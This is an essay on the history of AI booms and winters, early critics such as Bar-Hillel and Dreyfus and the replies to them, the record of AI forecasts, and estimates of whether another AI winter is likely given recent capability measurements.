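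Counting words in books has a different weakness, since people can keep using a technology but stop calling it artificial intelligence. In the 1990s companies went on automating decisions with hand-written rules, but they called it business logic. Neural-network researchers called their field machine learning. They started their own conference in 1987, and by the 2010s it was much larger than the main American AI conference.

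Haigh also warns that the decline may not have extended beyond the United States and Britain. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. AI teaching grew even in the United States, where the 1991 model curriculum for computer science made AI and robotics one of ten subjects every student should cover, though it allotted them only nine hours of lectures.

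### What improved in the meantime

Much of the technical progress of these years came from replacing hand-written rules with statistics. IBM had started work on speech recognition in the 1970s, hoping to sell more mainframe computers. Fred Jelinek's group there used a model that learned from a large body of text how likely one word is to follow another, instead of programming in the rules of English. For example, "flour" and "flower" sound the same, but "flour" follows "wheat" much more often in past sentences, so the program can choose it without any information about baking. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case.

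By 1984 Jelinek's system at IBM could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed a night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s an ordinary personal computer could transcribe continuous speech well enough to be useful, with software written by veterans of the IBM and Carnegie Mellon groups. This progress continued throughout the AI winter, but IBM did not regard Jelinek's work as AI, so whether it counts as AI progress depends partly on whose definition one uses.

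Pearl brought probability into the reasoning that expert systems had tried to do. Some of those systems attached a confidence figure to each conclusion, but calculated it using more or less arbitrary rules. Suppose a part is faulty in one machine out of a hundred, and a warning light comes on in 90% of faulty machines and 5% of sound ones. A programmer might write a rule that assigns 90% confidence to a fault whenever the light is on. But among 10,000 machines, the light will come on in 90 of the 100 faulty ones and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. A machine with its light on therefore has a 90 in 585 chance of being faulty, or about 15%. Pearl's Bayesian networks, described in his 1988 book, link many such probabilities so that one new observation correctly updates all the beliefs that depend on it. According to Russell, leading researchers from both the symbolic and the neural-network camps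 had adopted probabilistic methods within a few years.

Backpropagation reached a wide audience in 1986, the year that conference attendance peaked. Bell Labs was already training neural networks to read handwritten digits, using examples from the US Postal Service, which wanted to automate ZIP code reading. LeCun, Bengio and others turned this work into the cheque-reading system of 1996. Almost all of the period between backpropagation's wide publication and this commercial product fell within the winter.

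Chess has the longest continuous measurements. The gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results. A lead of 50 points means the stronger player should score about 57%, counting a draw as half a win, and a lead of 500 means about 95%. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2013) found that the best chess programs had gained around 50 points a year over four decades. At that rate, the best program would score about 95% against the best program of ten years earlier.

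The chess ratings show no sign of the winter that began in the late 1980s. Progress was fairly smooth from 1985 to 2007, at about 50 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the same Swedish rating list from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump it found, in 2008, equaled four years of normal progress and came partly from new hardware in the tests. The evidence is thinner for the supposed winter of the 1970s. Grace cites an estimate of about 40 points a year from 1960 to the mid-1990s, but an average over that long a period could hide a pause of a few years, and the early ratings are estimates for a small number of programs.

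Faster hardware accounts for roughly half of the gain in chess, though Grace calls the estimates very noisy. The hardware gains did not depend on AI funding, since computers were improving for other reasons, and they fit the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that slow hardware held AI back. The remaining gain, about 25 points a year, came from better programs.

Grace also points out that people tend to notice the problems on which progress has been fast, and that whatever is easy to measure may improve faster than what people care about. Her figures for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a kind of logic puzzle, show how large the first effect can be. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, but the researcher who compiled those times chose his examples to illustrate fast progress. In regular competitions between 2007 and 2011, performance improved by only 5–15%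 a year.

Some capabilities did level off. Programs that work out the grammar of a sentence went from 60–77% accuracy in 1989 to 90% in 1992, at about the time statistical methods took over, but had reached only 93% by 2008. The tests differed, so the comparison is rough. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, thought this pattern was usual in language and vision, where programs improved quickly at first and then reached a plateau well below human ability, after which progress was extremely slow. The speech recognition researcher Roger Moore thought error rates on ordinary conversation were settling at 20–50%.

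Those two judgements date from 2012, when neural networks were already disrupting the pattern. In 2009, Hinton and two students took only months at Microsoft to match a transcription system the company had been developing for more than a decade. In the 2012 image competition, AlexNet made errors on about 15% of pictures, while its rivals made errors on about 25%. Progress on both tasks had seemed to plateau because researchers were getting the last gains out of methods that a better one would soon replace.

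AI sales, startup funding and public attention stalled after the 1980s, but progress in what computers could do mostly did not. The exception was the attempt to reach broad intelligence by writing knowledge down as rules, which did stall. Rodney Brooks, a robot builder who later ran MIT's AI laboratory, complained at the start of the 1990s that nobody talked any more about reproducing the whole of human intelligence, and that the field was in "a retreat into specialized subproblems". Progress on those subproblems continued, and the methods behind it, particularly training on large amounts of data, underlie the present boom.

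It is harder to say whether the winter slowed that progress. Neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s, and more money and students might have helped them succeed sooner. But in the 1980s the money and students had gone overwhelmingly to expert systems, and Haigh thinks the loss of faith in the dominant methods made room for new ones.

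## Why early critics expected AI to stop short

By the time companies were buying expert systems, critics had been arguing for two decades that hand-written rules would never produce general intelligence. They thought AI's early successes were on problems different in kind from those that remained, so more of the same work would not solve the rest.

### Bar-Hillel and the box in the pen

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made this case about machine translation, a field he had helped to start. He thought that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his working time on it. By the end of 1958, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on it full time, and many of them believed a working system was close. After visiting most of the American groups, Bar-Hillel called this belief an illusion in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*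 (1960). Researchers had solved many problems quickly, but those were the simplest ones.

His main argument is in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. A boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." The word "pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator usually has to choose between two different words. English readers choose the playpen without noticing that they have chosen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same. His argument runs as follows:

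- A good translation requires the right meaning of "pen".
- Grammar and the neighbouring words do not settle which meaning is right. Readers settle it because they know that a toy box fits inside a playpen and does not fit inside a writing pen.
- Computers lack this knowledge, and supplying everything of the kind would mean giving them a "universal encyclopedia", which he thought absurd.
- So computers cannot translate as well as a qualified person without human help.

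The usual reply to the second premise was that a program could look at more of the surrounding text. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had prompted much of the research, had suggested that enough words on either side would always settle a word's meaning. Bar-Hillel answered that this was true only for an intelligent reader. A program that translates "pen" as the writing tool whenever "inkstand" appears nearby, he pointed out, gets "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

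He defended the third premise by arguing that people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People don't store all these facts but infer them when needed. He conceded that a machine might make the same inferences, but knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

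Bar-Hillel also thought researchers overestimated their progress. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 3^4, or 81, renderings remain. But those four words are the hard ones, so the program has done less of the work than the drop in renderings suggests. Bar-Hillel compared this mistake to what other researchers had called the "80% fallacy". He expected the last fifth of the work to take many times as much effort as the rest, and a few per cent to be impossible.

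Bar-Hillel wanted translation research to continue, with people correcting the machine's output. Oettinger (1963), who had built one of the first mechanical dictionaries, broadly agreed with Bar-Hillel's critique. By then, Bar-Hillel (1962) had said that fully automatic translation would never come close to the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts.

The third premise is the weak point. Bar-Hillel showed that a translator needs knowledge of the world, but he assumed that people would have to write this knowledge down for the machine. He mentioned another possibility himself in the main survey, where he said he did not believe that machines would ever translate consistently well unless their programs enabled them to learn "in a sophisticated sense".

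### Dreyfus and the man in the tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus extended this kind of criticism to the whole of AI. His brother Stuart worked at RAND, the research organisation where Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had begun their work on AI. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus through Stuart to evaluate that work, and Dreyfus concluded that it was on the wrong track.

*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) began by describing a pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty. In 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A program at Los Alamos had already played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board. Dreyfus wrote that nine years after that program, the only improvement was that machines played poorly on a full-sized board. In 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten the chess program that Simon wrote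 with Newell and Clifford Shaw. That year Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, expected machines to be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but they were not. Dreyfus found the same pattern in machine translation, on which five American government agencies had spent about $16 million.

Dreyfus explained the pattern by three human abilities that he thought programs lacked, one of which he called "fringe consciousness". In one recorded game, a chess player says he notices that an opposing rook is undefended, and only then starts working through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon believed that players consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, which Dreyfus thought were too few for the player to have found the rook by checking everything. He concluded that the rest of the board had drawn the player's attention to the rook, without the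 player examining the board piece by piece.

Dreyfus also doubted that a program could tell what is essential in a problem from what is not. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned logic proofs, but they had first sorted its twelve operations themselves, into eight essential and four inessential. Dreyfus argued that a program would need another program to tell it how to do this sorting, and so on without end.

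The remaining ability was tolerating ambiguity. A word's meaning depends on its context, and the context depends on what its words mean. People can leave both partly open, but Dreyfus thought a computer needed every term fixed in advance and so could not settle either without first settling the other.

Dreyfus's more general argument used the example of a horse race. A bettor usually looks at the horse's age, its past results and its jockey. But almost anything might matter, such as whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A computer that examined every possible fact would never finish, and one that excluded some in advance would sometimes miss a fact that decided the race. He said people avoid this dilemma because such facts can stay on the fringe of their awareness until they matter. He concluded that digital computers could not match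 people at tasks where the relevant facts were open-ended.

From this he worked out which activities computers could manage. The last column of the table adds what happened later.

| Activity | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Looking up words one by one | Programmable | Routine |
| Simple formal tasks | Noughts and crosses, checkers | Programmable | In 2007 researchers proved that perfect play in checkers ends in a draw |
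| Complex formal tasks | Chess, Go | Programmable to a small extent | Programs beat the world chess champion in 1997 and a leading Go player in 2016 |
| Informal tasks | Ordinary language, riddles, distorted patterns | Not programmable | Neural networks were reading handwritten cheques by 1996, and language models now translate and converse |

AI researchers generally treated intelligence as a continuum and believed their programs were moving along it. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early anthology of AI papers, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flying to the moon.

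This mistake became known as the first-step fallacy. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article that used the name for assuming that success with a simple system is the first step to a practical, intelligent machine. The inference holds only if the method keeps working all the way to the goal. Early success is poor evidence that it will if the easy cases lack what makes the others hard, as when a program translates sentences that require no knowledge of playpens. But the limits of one method are also little evidence about the next method. Dreyfus accepted this, pointing out that people eventually made gold from lead and reached the moon after they gave up alchemy and tree-climbing.

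In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus traced the researchers' confidence to four assumptions. The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete steps, with something like on-off switches. The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information. The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can express all knowledge, and the ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts independent of one another. AI in general doesn't need all four, since engineers can build a machine that works nothing like a brain. Symbolic AI depended most on the last two, because its programmers had to turn what people know into separate statements.

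### Papert's reply

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, who would later write *Perceptrons* with Minsky, accused Dreyfus of technical incompetence and of treating one program's failure as proof that no program could succeed.

Papert had an effective answer to Dreyfus's horse race example. A computer that ignores some facts will sometimes do worse than a person, but so will another person. Dreyfus had compared the machine with a bettor who never overlooks anything, a mistake Papert called the "superhuman human fallacy". Dreyfus's argument shows that a finite machine can't be infallible, but not that it must fall short of ordinary human ability.

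Papert also complained that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from the small machines of the 1950s and early 1960s, without asking what one with a million times the capacity could do. Dreyfus had classed checkers as simpler in kind than chess, partly because he thought a program could explore every possibility up to twenty moves deep. Papert put the average number of legal moves in checkers at about seven, which gives 7^20, or 80 quadrillion, sequences. At a million a second, checking them would take about 2,500 years. No program played checkers that way, so checkers differed from chess at most in degree.

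Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert later arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. He protested that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. That was a fair defence of the sentence, but he had used those programs' poor play as evidence that AI was nearing a limit.

Papert argued that what Dreyfus called stagnation was a sign that the field was maturing. The first aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later engineers worked on specific technical problems and might never build one. Outsiders who judged each AI project by how intelligent its finished program seemed would miss this kind of progress. They would also miss recent progress if, like Dreyfus, they took most of their examples from a 1963 anthology.

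Papert's own account of intelligence was less successful. He thought intelligence came from knowledge and from operations on that knowledge, so an intelligent system would have to be very large. He saw the main obstacles as money and a shortage of talented people. Lenat's Cyc, which followed much the same idea, never produced general intelligence. Papert also dismissed as romantics those who expected intelligence to emerge from machines that were "randomly connected" or "self-organizing". That description roughly fits a modern neural network, which typically starts training with random weights.

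### Moravec's explanation: slow computers

The roboticist Hans Moravec offered a different explanation for the pattern Dreyfus had noticed. People are bad at arithmetic and very good at seeing. In *Rise of the Robots* he estimated that people use hundreds of billions of neurons to do in minutes a calculation that a few hundred neurons, suitably rewired, could do in milliseconds. On this view, early programs did well at logic and arithmetic because these take little computing, and badly at perception because evolution had given people enormous computing power for it. Easy and hard tasks would then differ in how much computing they need, whereas Dreyfus thought they differed in kind.

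Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get faster hardware. From about 1960 to 1990, a typical AI program still ran at around one million instructions per second (1 MIPS), because as computers became much cheaper, research groups bought more machines for more people rather than faster ones.

To show how little this was, Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated the computing power of the brain from the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye:

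- About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. They do so about ten times a second, which makes ten million reports a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such report, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

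A 1 MIPS computer thus had a thousandth of a retina's power. The fastest supercomputers of 1998 managed a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec extrapolated the hardware trend and predicted that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s. His 1988 book *Mind Children* had given about the same date for personal computers.

A 500 MIPS machine in 1998 needed to become 200,000 times faster to match Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, which is between 17 and 18 doublings. At eighteen months per doubling, that takes 26 years and ends in 2024. Even if matching the brain required a thousand times more computing power than Moravec thought, the ten extra doublings would delay the date by only fifteen years, provided the trend continued.

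The hardware forecast was roughly right. A graphics card that Nvidia released in 2022 for about $1,600 performs around 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, compared with Moravec's figure of 100 trillion instructions, though the units differ and the card reaches full speed only on suitable tasks. But Moravec scaled up from the retina by size, and nobody knows whether the rest of the brain computes in a similar way. His figure also covers only the computing power needed to run a mind once someone has the right program. It leaves out the computing needed to produce that program, and companies now train their largest networks on thousands of chips for weeks or months.

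Moravec was right that the small computers of the 1970s were an obstacle, but Dreyfus was also right that larger ones would not be enough for the methods of his day. If hardware had been the main obstacle, faster computers should have made the old programs succeed. Better hardware did account for about half of the gains in chess programs, but expert systems and Cyc still lacked common sense in the 2000s, when far faster computers were available. Backpropagation gave neural networks a better method, but it was not enough until researchers had much faster chips and far more examples.

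### Searle and Penrose

Two later critics argued from principle rather than from AI's record. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to assemble answers that look like a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program only manipulates symbols by their shape, and that can't by itself supply the meaning that understanding requires. Many of his critics replied that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system might understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still understand nothing.

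Even if Searle is right about understanding, his argument puts no limit on what a machine can do, because he grants from the start that its answers are perfect. A machine that understood nothing in his sense could still translate a treaty or design a better chip. Papert had already warned in 1968 against confusing what a machine can do with whether it has an "inner experience" like ours.

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that there is a limit to what computers can do. His argument starts from Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so their insight can't come from following those rules, or any others that a computer could run. He suggested that the brain relies on physics that no computer can simulate.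 The standard objection is that the statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and mathematicians have no guarantee that their own reasoning is consistent, since they make mistakes, as a machine may too.

The librarian Mortimer Taube had used Gödel's theorem against AI in 1961. Muehlhauser found that Taube never answered the obvious question of why a machine can't be intelligent without violating the theorem if the brain can. Penrose did have an answer, but it depends on physics for which there is little evidence. Even if he were right, his argument would show only that machines can't have a certain kind of mathematical insight. It would give little reason to doubt that they could translate, program or do most office work.

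### How the critics' claims have fared

The critics were right about symbolic AI. Over-optimism alone can't explain its failure. Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM that equally optimistic forecasts about computer graphics, databases and communication between computers eventually came true, while the methods of early AI never delivered what Simon had promised. Muehlhauser expected to side with the AI researchers against Dreyfus, but after reading Dreyfus's 1965 report he judged its criticism largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

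Their wider claims about computers have held up much less well. Large language models of 2025 and 2026 usually have no trouble telling a playpen from a writing pen in context. Bar-Hillel's sentence is now a poor test, because his article and many discussions of it are online and may be in the training data, so new sentences of the same kind are better. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a set of them, including one about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. Working out what "it" refers to takes the same knowledge of relative sizes as Bar-Hillel's example. By 2019 language models were answering more than 90% of such questions correctly. Some of that success came from word associations that let a model guess, so it did not prove that those models had common sense. But today's models hold long conversations about everyday situations that nobody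 prepared for them, which is much harder to explain by word associations.

The models learned about boxes and pens by predicting words in enormous amounts of text, without anyone writing a universal encyclopedia for them. Bar-Hillel had allowed for machines that learn, but in his survey he also warned researchers against overestimating statistics, the approach these models later used to learn.

Dreyfus's position is harder to judge because he was inconsistent about which computers he was criticizing. Muehlhauser thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one that followed the symbolic methods of the day, and on that reading Dreyfus was right. But Dreyfus also wrote that processing ordinary language would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype. Current language models run on digital chips, so this claim was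 wrong.

One of Dreyfus's own sources contained an answer to his objection. He quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who suggested in 1961 that language and pattern recognition might need a machine in which no single part has a simple job and groups of parts work together. In the same talk, which Muehlhauser quotes at greater length, Shannon said that a computer can imitate any machine that people can describe exactly. Engineers can describe a neural network exactly, even when they can't say what each connection contributes, so a digital computer can run one. Dreyfus later took neural networks seriously, and in an essay with his brother Stuart he treated them as a rival to symbolic AI.

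Some groups in the 1950s wanted to settle for machine translation that always read smoothly and was right about 95% of the time. Bar-Hillel thought this dangerous, because readers would have few clues to which sentences were wrong and might act on them. He preferred a rough translation that marked the uncertain passages for a human editor. This warning still applies to language models, which translate smoothly and with far fewer errors than he thought possible. Someone who can't read the original still has little way of spotting the errors that remain.

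## Whether past stalls and failed forecasts predict another stall

Many people who expect the present AI boom to fail rely more on the field's record of missed forecasts and lost funding than on any argument about how the programs work. But that record is evidence about forecasters and funders, so using it to predict the future of the technology requires a further argument.

### The early forecasts in context

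The best-known forecasts come from a talk Herbert Simon gave at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh in November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. When a professor asked him about the chess prediction four decades later, Simon (1998) told him to read the whole article to understand the reasons for all four predictions.

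Deep Blue beat the world chess champion forty years after the talk. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s. Both took about four times as long as Simon had predicted. Yet chess programs gained roughly 50 rating points a year over much of that time. Simon missed the date because the programs had further to go than he thought, which can happen without a stall.

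In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this forecast, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. But Simon was describing which jobs it would pay to automate, and he still thought machines would be able to do all of them. Some retellings do exaggerate his forecast. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that in 1960 Simon predicted general-purpose superhuman intelligence within a decade, but Simon allowed two decades and predicted only that machines would be able to do the work people can do.

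In 1961 Marvin Minsky, then 33, said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016, before any had. In 1967 he wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation", but a generation later they had not.

Minsky may never have made the prediction most often used against him. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach's article is unreliable in other ways. He described Shakey, a robot at SRI, hurrying from office to office, but Bert Raphael, who worked on it, said the laboratory was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never gave him a demonstration. Darrach also misspelled the robot's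 name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later claimed to have shared McCarthy's view that success would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser could trace that remark back only to 1981, so Minsky may have remembered himself as more cautious than he was.

Between 1959 and 1970, the British mathematician I. J. Good pushed back his central forecast for machine intelligence by fifteen years. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if anyone built one within a century. That gives a central date of 1979 and a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. Part of the shift may be because he was by then forecasting a more capable machine.

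Many people at the time did not share this optimism. At a panel in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a computer of the day could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who later chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

The best evidence of what ordinary researchers expected is a 1972 poll reported by Donald Michie. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, it covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, and little is known about how they were chosen. Of the 63 who answered a question about when computers would have adult human intelligence, 17 (27%) expected this within 20 years, 20 (32%) chose 50 years, and 26 (41%) chose more than 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer of 50 years was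 more cautious than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys. The form offered only about five options, so some who chose 50 years may have meant 35. Even so, the poll had 67 respondents, while Grace counts eleven other known forecasts from before 1980.

Muehlhauser dates the peak of hype about human-level AI to 1956–1973. The collection of forecasts he used includes only three from the next two decades that give a date for it. Two came from Moravec and one from the computer scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power and had little to do with expert systems. This counts against the view that bold forecasts of human-level AI lead to winters. The boldest forecasts came before the 1970s, but there was probably no general winter in that decade, and the boom that did end in one was based on sales of programs for narrow tasks.

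### Forecasts that stay twenty years ahead

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) checked this against 95 dated predictions from 1950 onwards. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they labelled expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen of the 95 predictions had already failed, and these failed predictions looked much like the others.

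They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the law doesn't seem to hold.

The paper also claimed that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, but this rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column supposedly separating the two groups recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong sorted the forecasters again:

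| Group | Predicted 10–25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working towards human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but they suggest that the joke fits futurists and people who had chosen to work on human-level AI much better than it fits other AI researchers. The collection also over-represents a few social circles. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in a later version came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and a single series of interviews.

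In a companion study, Muehlhauser (2016) also saw the expected arrival date of human-level AI slip by about a year per year, as Bostrom described. He suggests that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems unreasonable without a clear path to it, and anything later seems overconfident. If he is right, a forecast of twenty years is no evidence that human-level AI is close, and its failure is little evidence that human-level AI is far off.

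Some recent forecasters have been too cautious about AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked 69 forecasts from a prize competition on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models, but overestimated growth in the power of the largest supercomputers and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that the last two measures are very informative about AI, since the supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations.

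### The argument from past winters

The argument that AI will stall again because it has stalled before needs three premises:

1. AI stalled after its earlier booms.
2. The present boom is like those booms.
3. The causes that ended them are still at work.

Popular versions of the argument tend to focus on the first premise. Briefly's *Is another 'AI winter' coming?* describes the next winter as "at least the fourth". The evidence from the 1970s and 1980s points to one clear international winter, during which technical capability mostly kept improving. The record therefore supports forecasts of a decline in funding, sales and attention much better than forecasts of a stall in what AI can do.

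Forecasters often use Laplace's rule of succession to turn a record like this into a probability. If something has happened in *S* out of *T* trials, the rule gives the chance of its happening in the next trial as (*S* + 1) ÷ (*T* + 2). If each of the 70 years since the Dartmouth workshop is a trial and there has been one winter, the chance of a new winter starting next year is 2 in 72, or 2.8%. If that yearly chance stays constant, the chance of a new winter starting within ten years is about 25%. With two past winters, the yearly chance is 3 in 72 and the ten-year chance is about 35%.

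These figures are slightly too high, because every year that passes without a winter should lower the estimate for the next. The rule can also give different answers depending on whether a trial is a year, a month or a decade. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) corrects both problems. It gives the chance of no new winter in the next *t* years as (1 + *t*/*T*) raised to the power −(*S* + 1), where *T* is the number of years observed and *S* is the number of past winters. With one winter in 70 years, the chance of no winter in the next 10 is (80/70)^−2, or 77%, so the chance of a winter is 23%. With two past winters, it is 33%.

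The table shows how much the answer depends on how one reads the history.

| Reading of the past 70 years | Chance of a new winter within ten years |
|---|---|
| No winters | 12.5% |
| One winter | 23% |
| One winter, leaving out the 20 years it lasted | 31% |
| Two winters | 33% |
| Three winters | 41% |

The third row uses only about 50 of the 70 years, because a new winter could hardly begin during an existing one.

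The 23% deserves little weight even if there was exactly one winter. One event in 70 years is compatible with winters coming, on average, every 15 years or every 200 years. The same calculation gives a 90% range of 5% to 49% for the underlying ten-year chance, and the 23% is the average across all the possibilities. The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year, whether or not there is a boom that could collapse.

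Someone who accepts the argument might prefer to count booms. There were two before this one. If only one of them ended in a winter, Laplace's rule puts the chance that this one will at 2 in 4, and if both did, the chance is 3 in 4. These estimates are much higher, but they are based on even less data and don't predict when the winter would begin.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* contrasts forecasts of human extinction with insurers' estimates of a driver's risk. Insurers have records of many similar drivers, but forecasters of extinction have no comparable set of past cases. Forecasters of AI winters have slightly more evidence to draw on, since at least one winter has happened, but their forecasts still depend on whether the present boom is similar enough to the earlier ones.

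Haigh finds similarities between twentieth-century AI and today's. In both periods, promoters hyped AI heavily, applied the name to an arbitrary collection of techniques, and needed the fastest computers available. But twentieth-century AI was mostly academic, depended on government money, and rarely left the laboratory, while today's is mostly commercial, depends on investors, and is widely used. These differences matter because the expert-system market collapsed largely when customers could not maintain the rules in the systems they had bought, and chatbot users have no rules to maintain.

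*The prospect of an AI winter*, a 2023 forum post, attributes past winters mainly to a failure to produce impressive results. It responds to William Eden, who had predicted a winter because he thought AI was unreliable, computer hardware was running out of room to improve, and the products would not make enough money. On reliability, the post argues that people notice the hardest things a model can do, which it often gets wrong, and forget the older tasks that it now gets right. When given examples to follow, GPT-3 had failed all 50 attempts to sort a list of ten single-digit numbers, while a later version sorted all five lists in a small test.

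The post puts the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5%, where a winter means that annual investment in AI worldwide falls by at least half. Applied from the same date, Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives about 18% if there was one past winter. The two figures use different definitions, but most of the gap comes from a judgement that present-day AI works much better than expert systems did. That judgement can be tested against what has happened since.

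### Claims that progress has hit a wall

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it, and larger runs had driven much of the progress since 2018. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote the 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, said the reports confirmed what he had been arguing.

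By then the laboratories were putting more effort into another stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. That September, OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a model trained this way to work through a problem at length before answering. Speech recognition had also seemed to plateau just before researchers changed their method.

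Two measurements help show what happened next. The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index, which estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of models together. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time skilled people take, and most of the tasks are in software.

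| Model | Date | Epoch's index | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

Epoch's index shows no sign of a stall around December 2024. Its best score rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months before then and by about 25 points in the 21 months after. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019.

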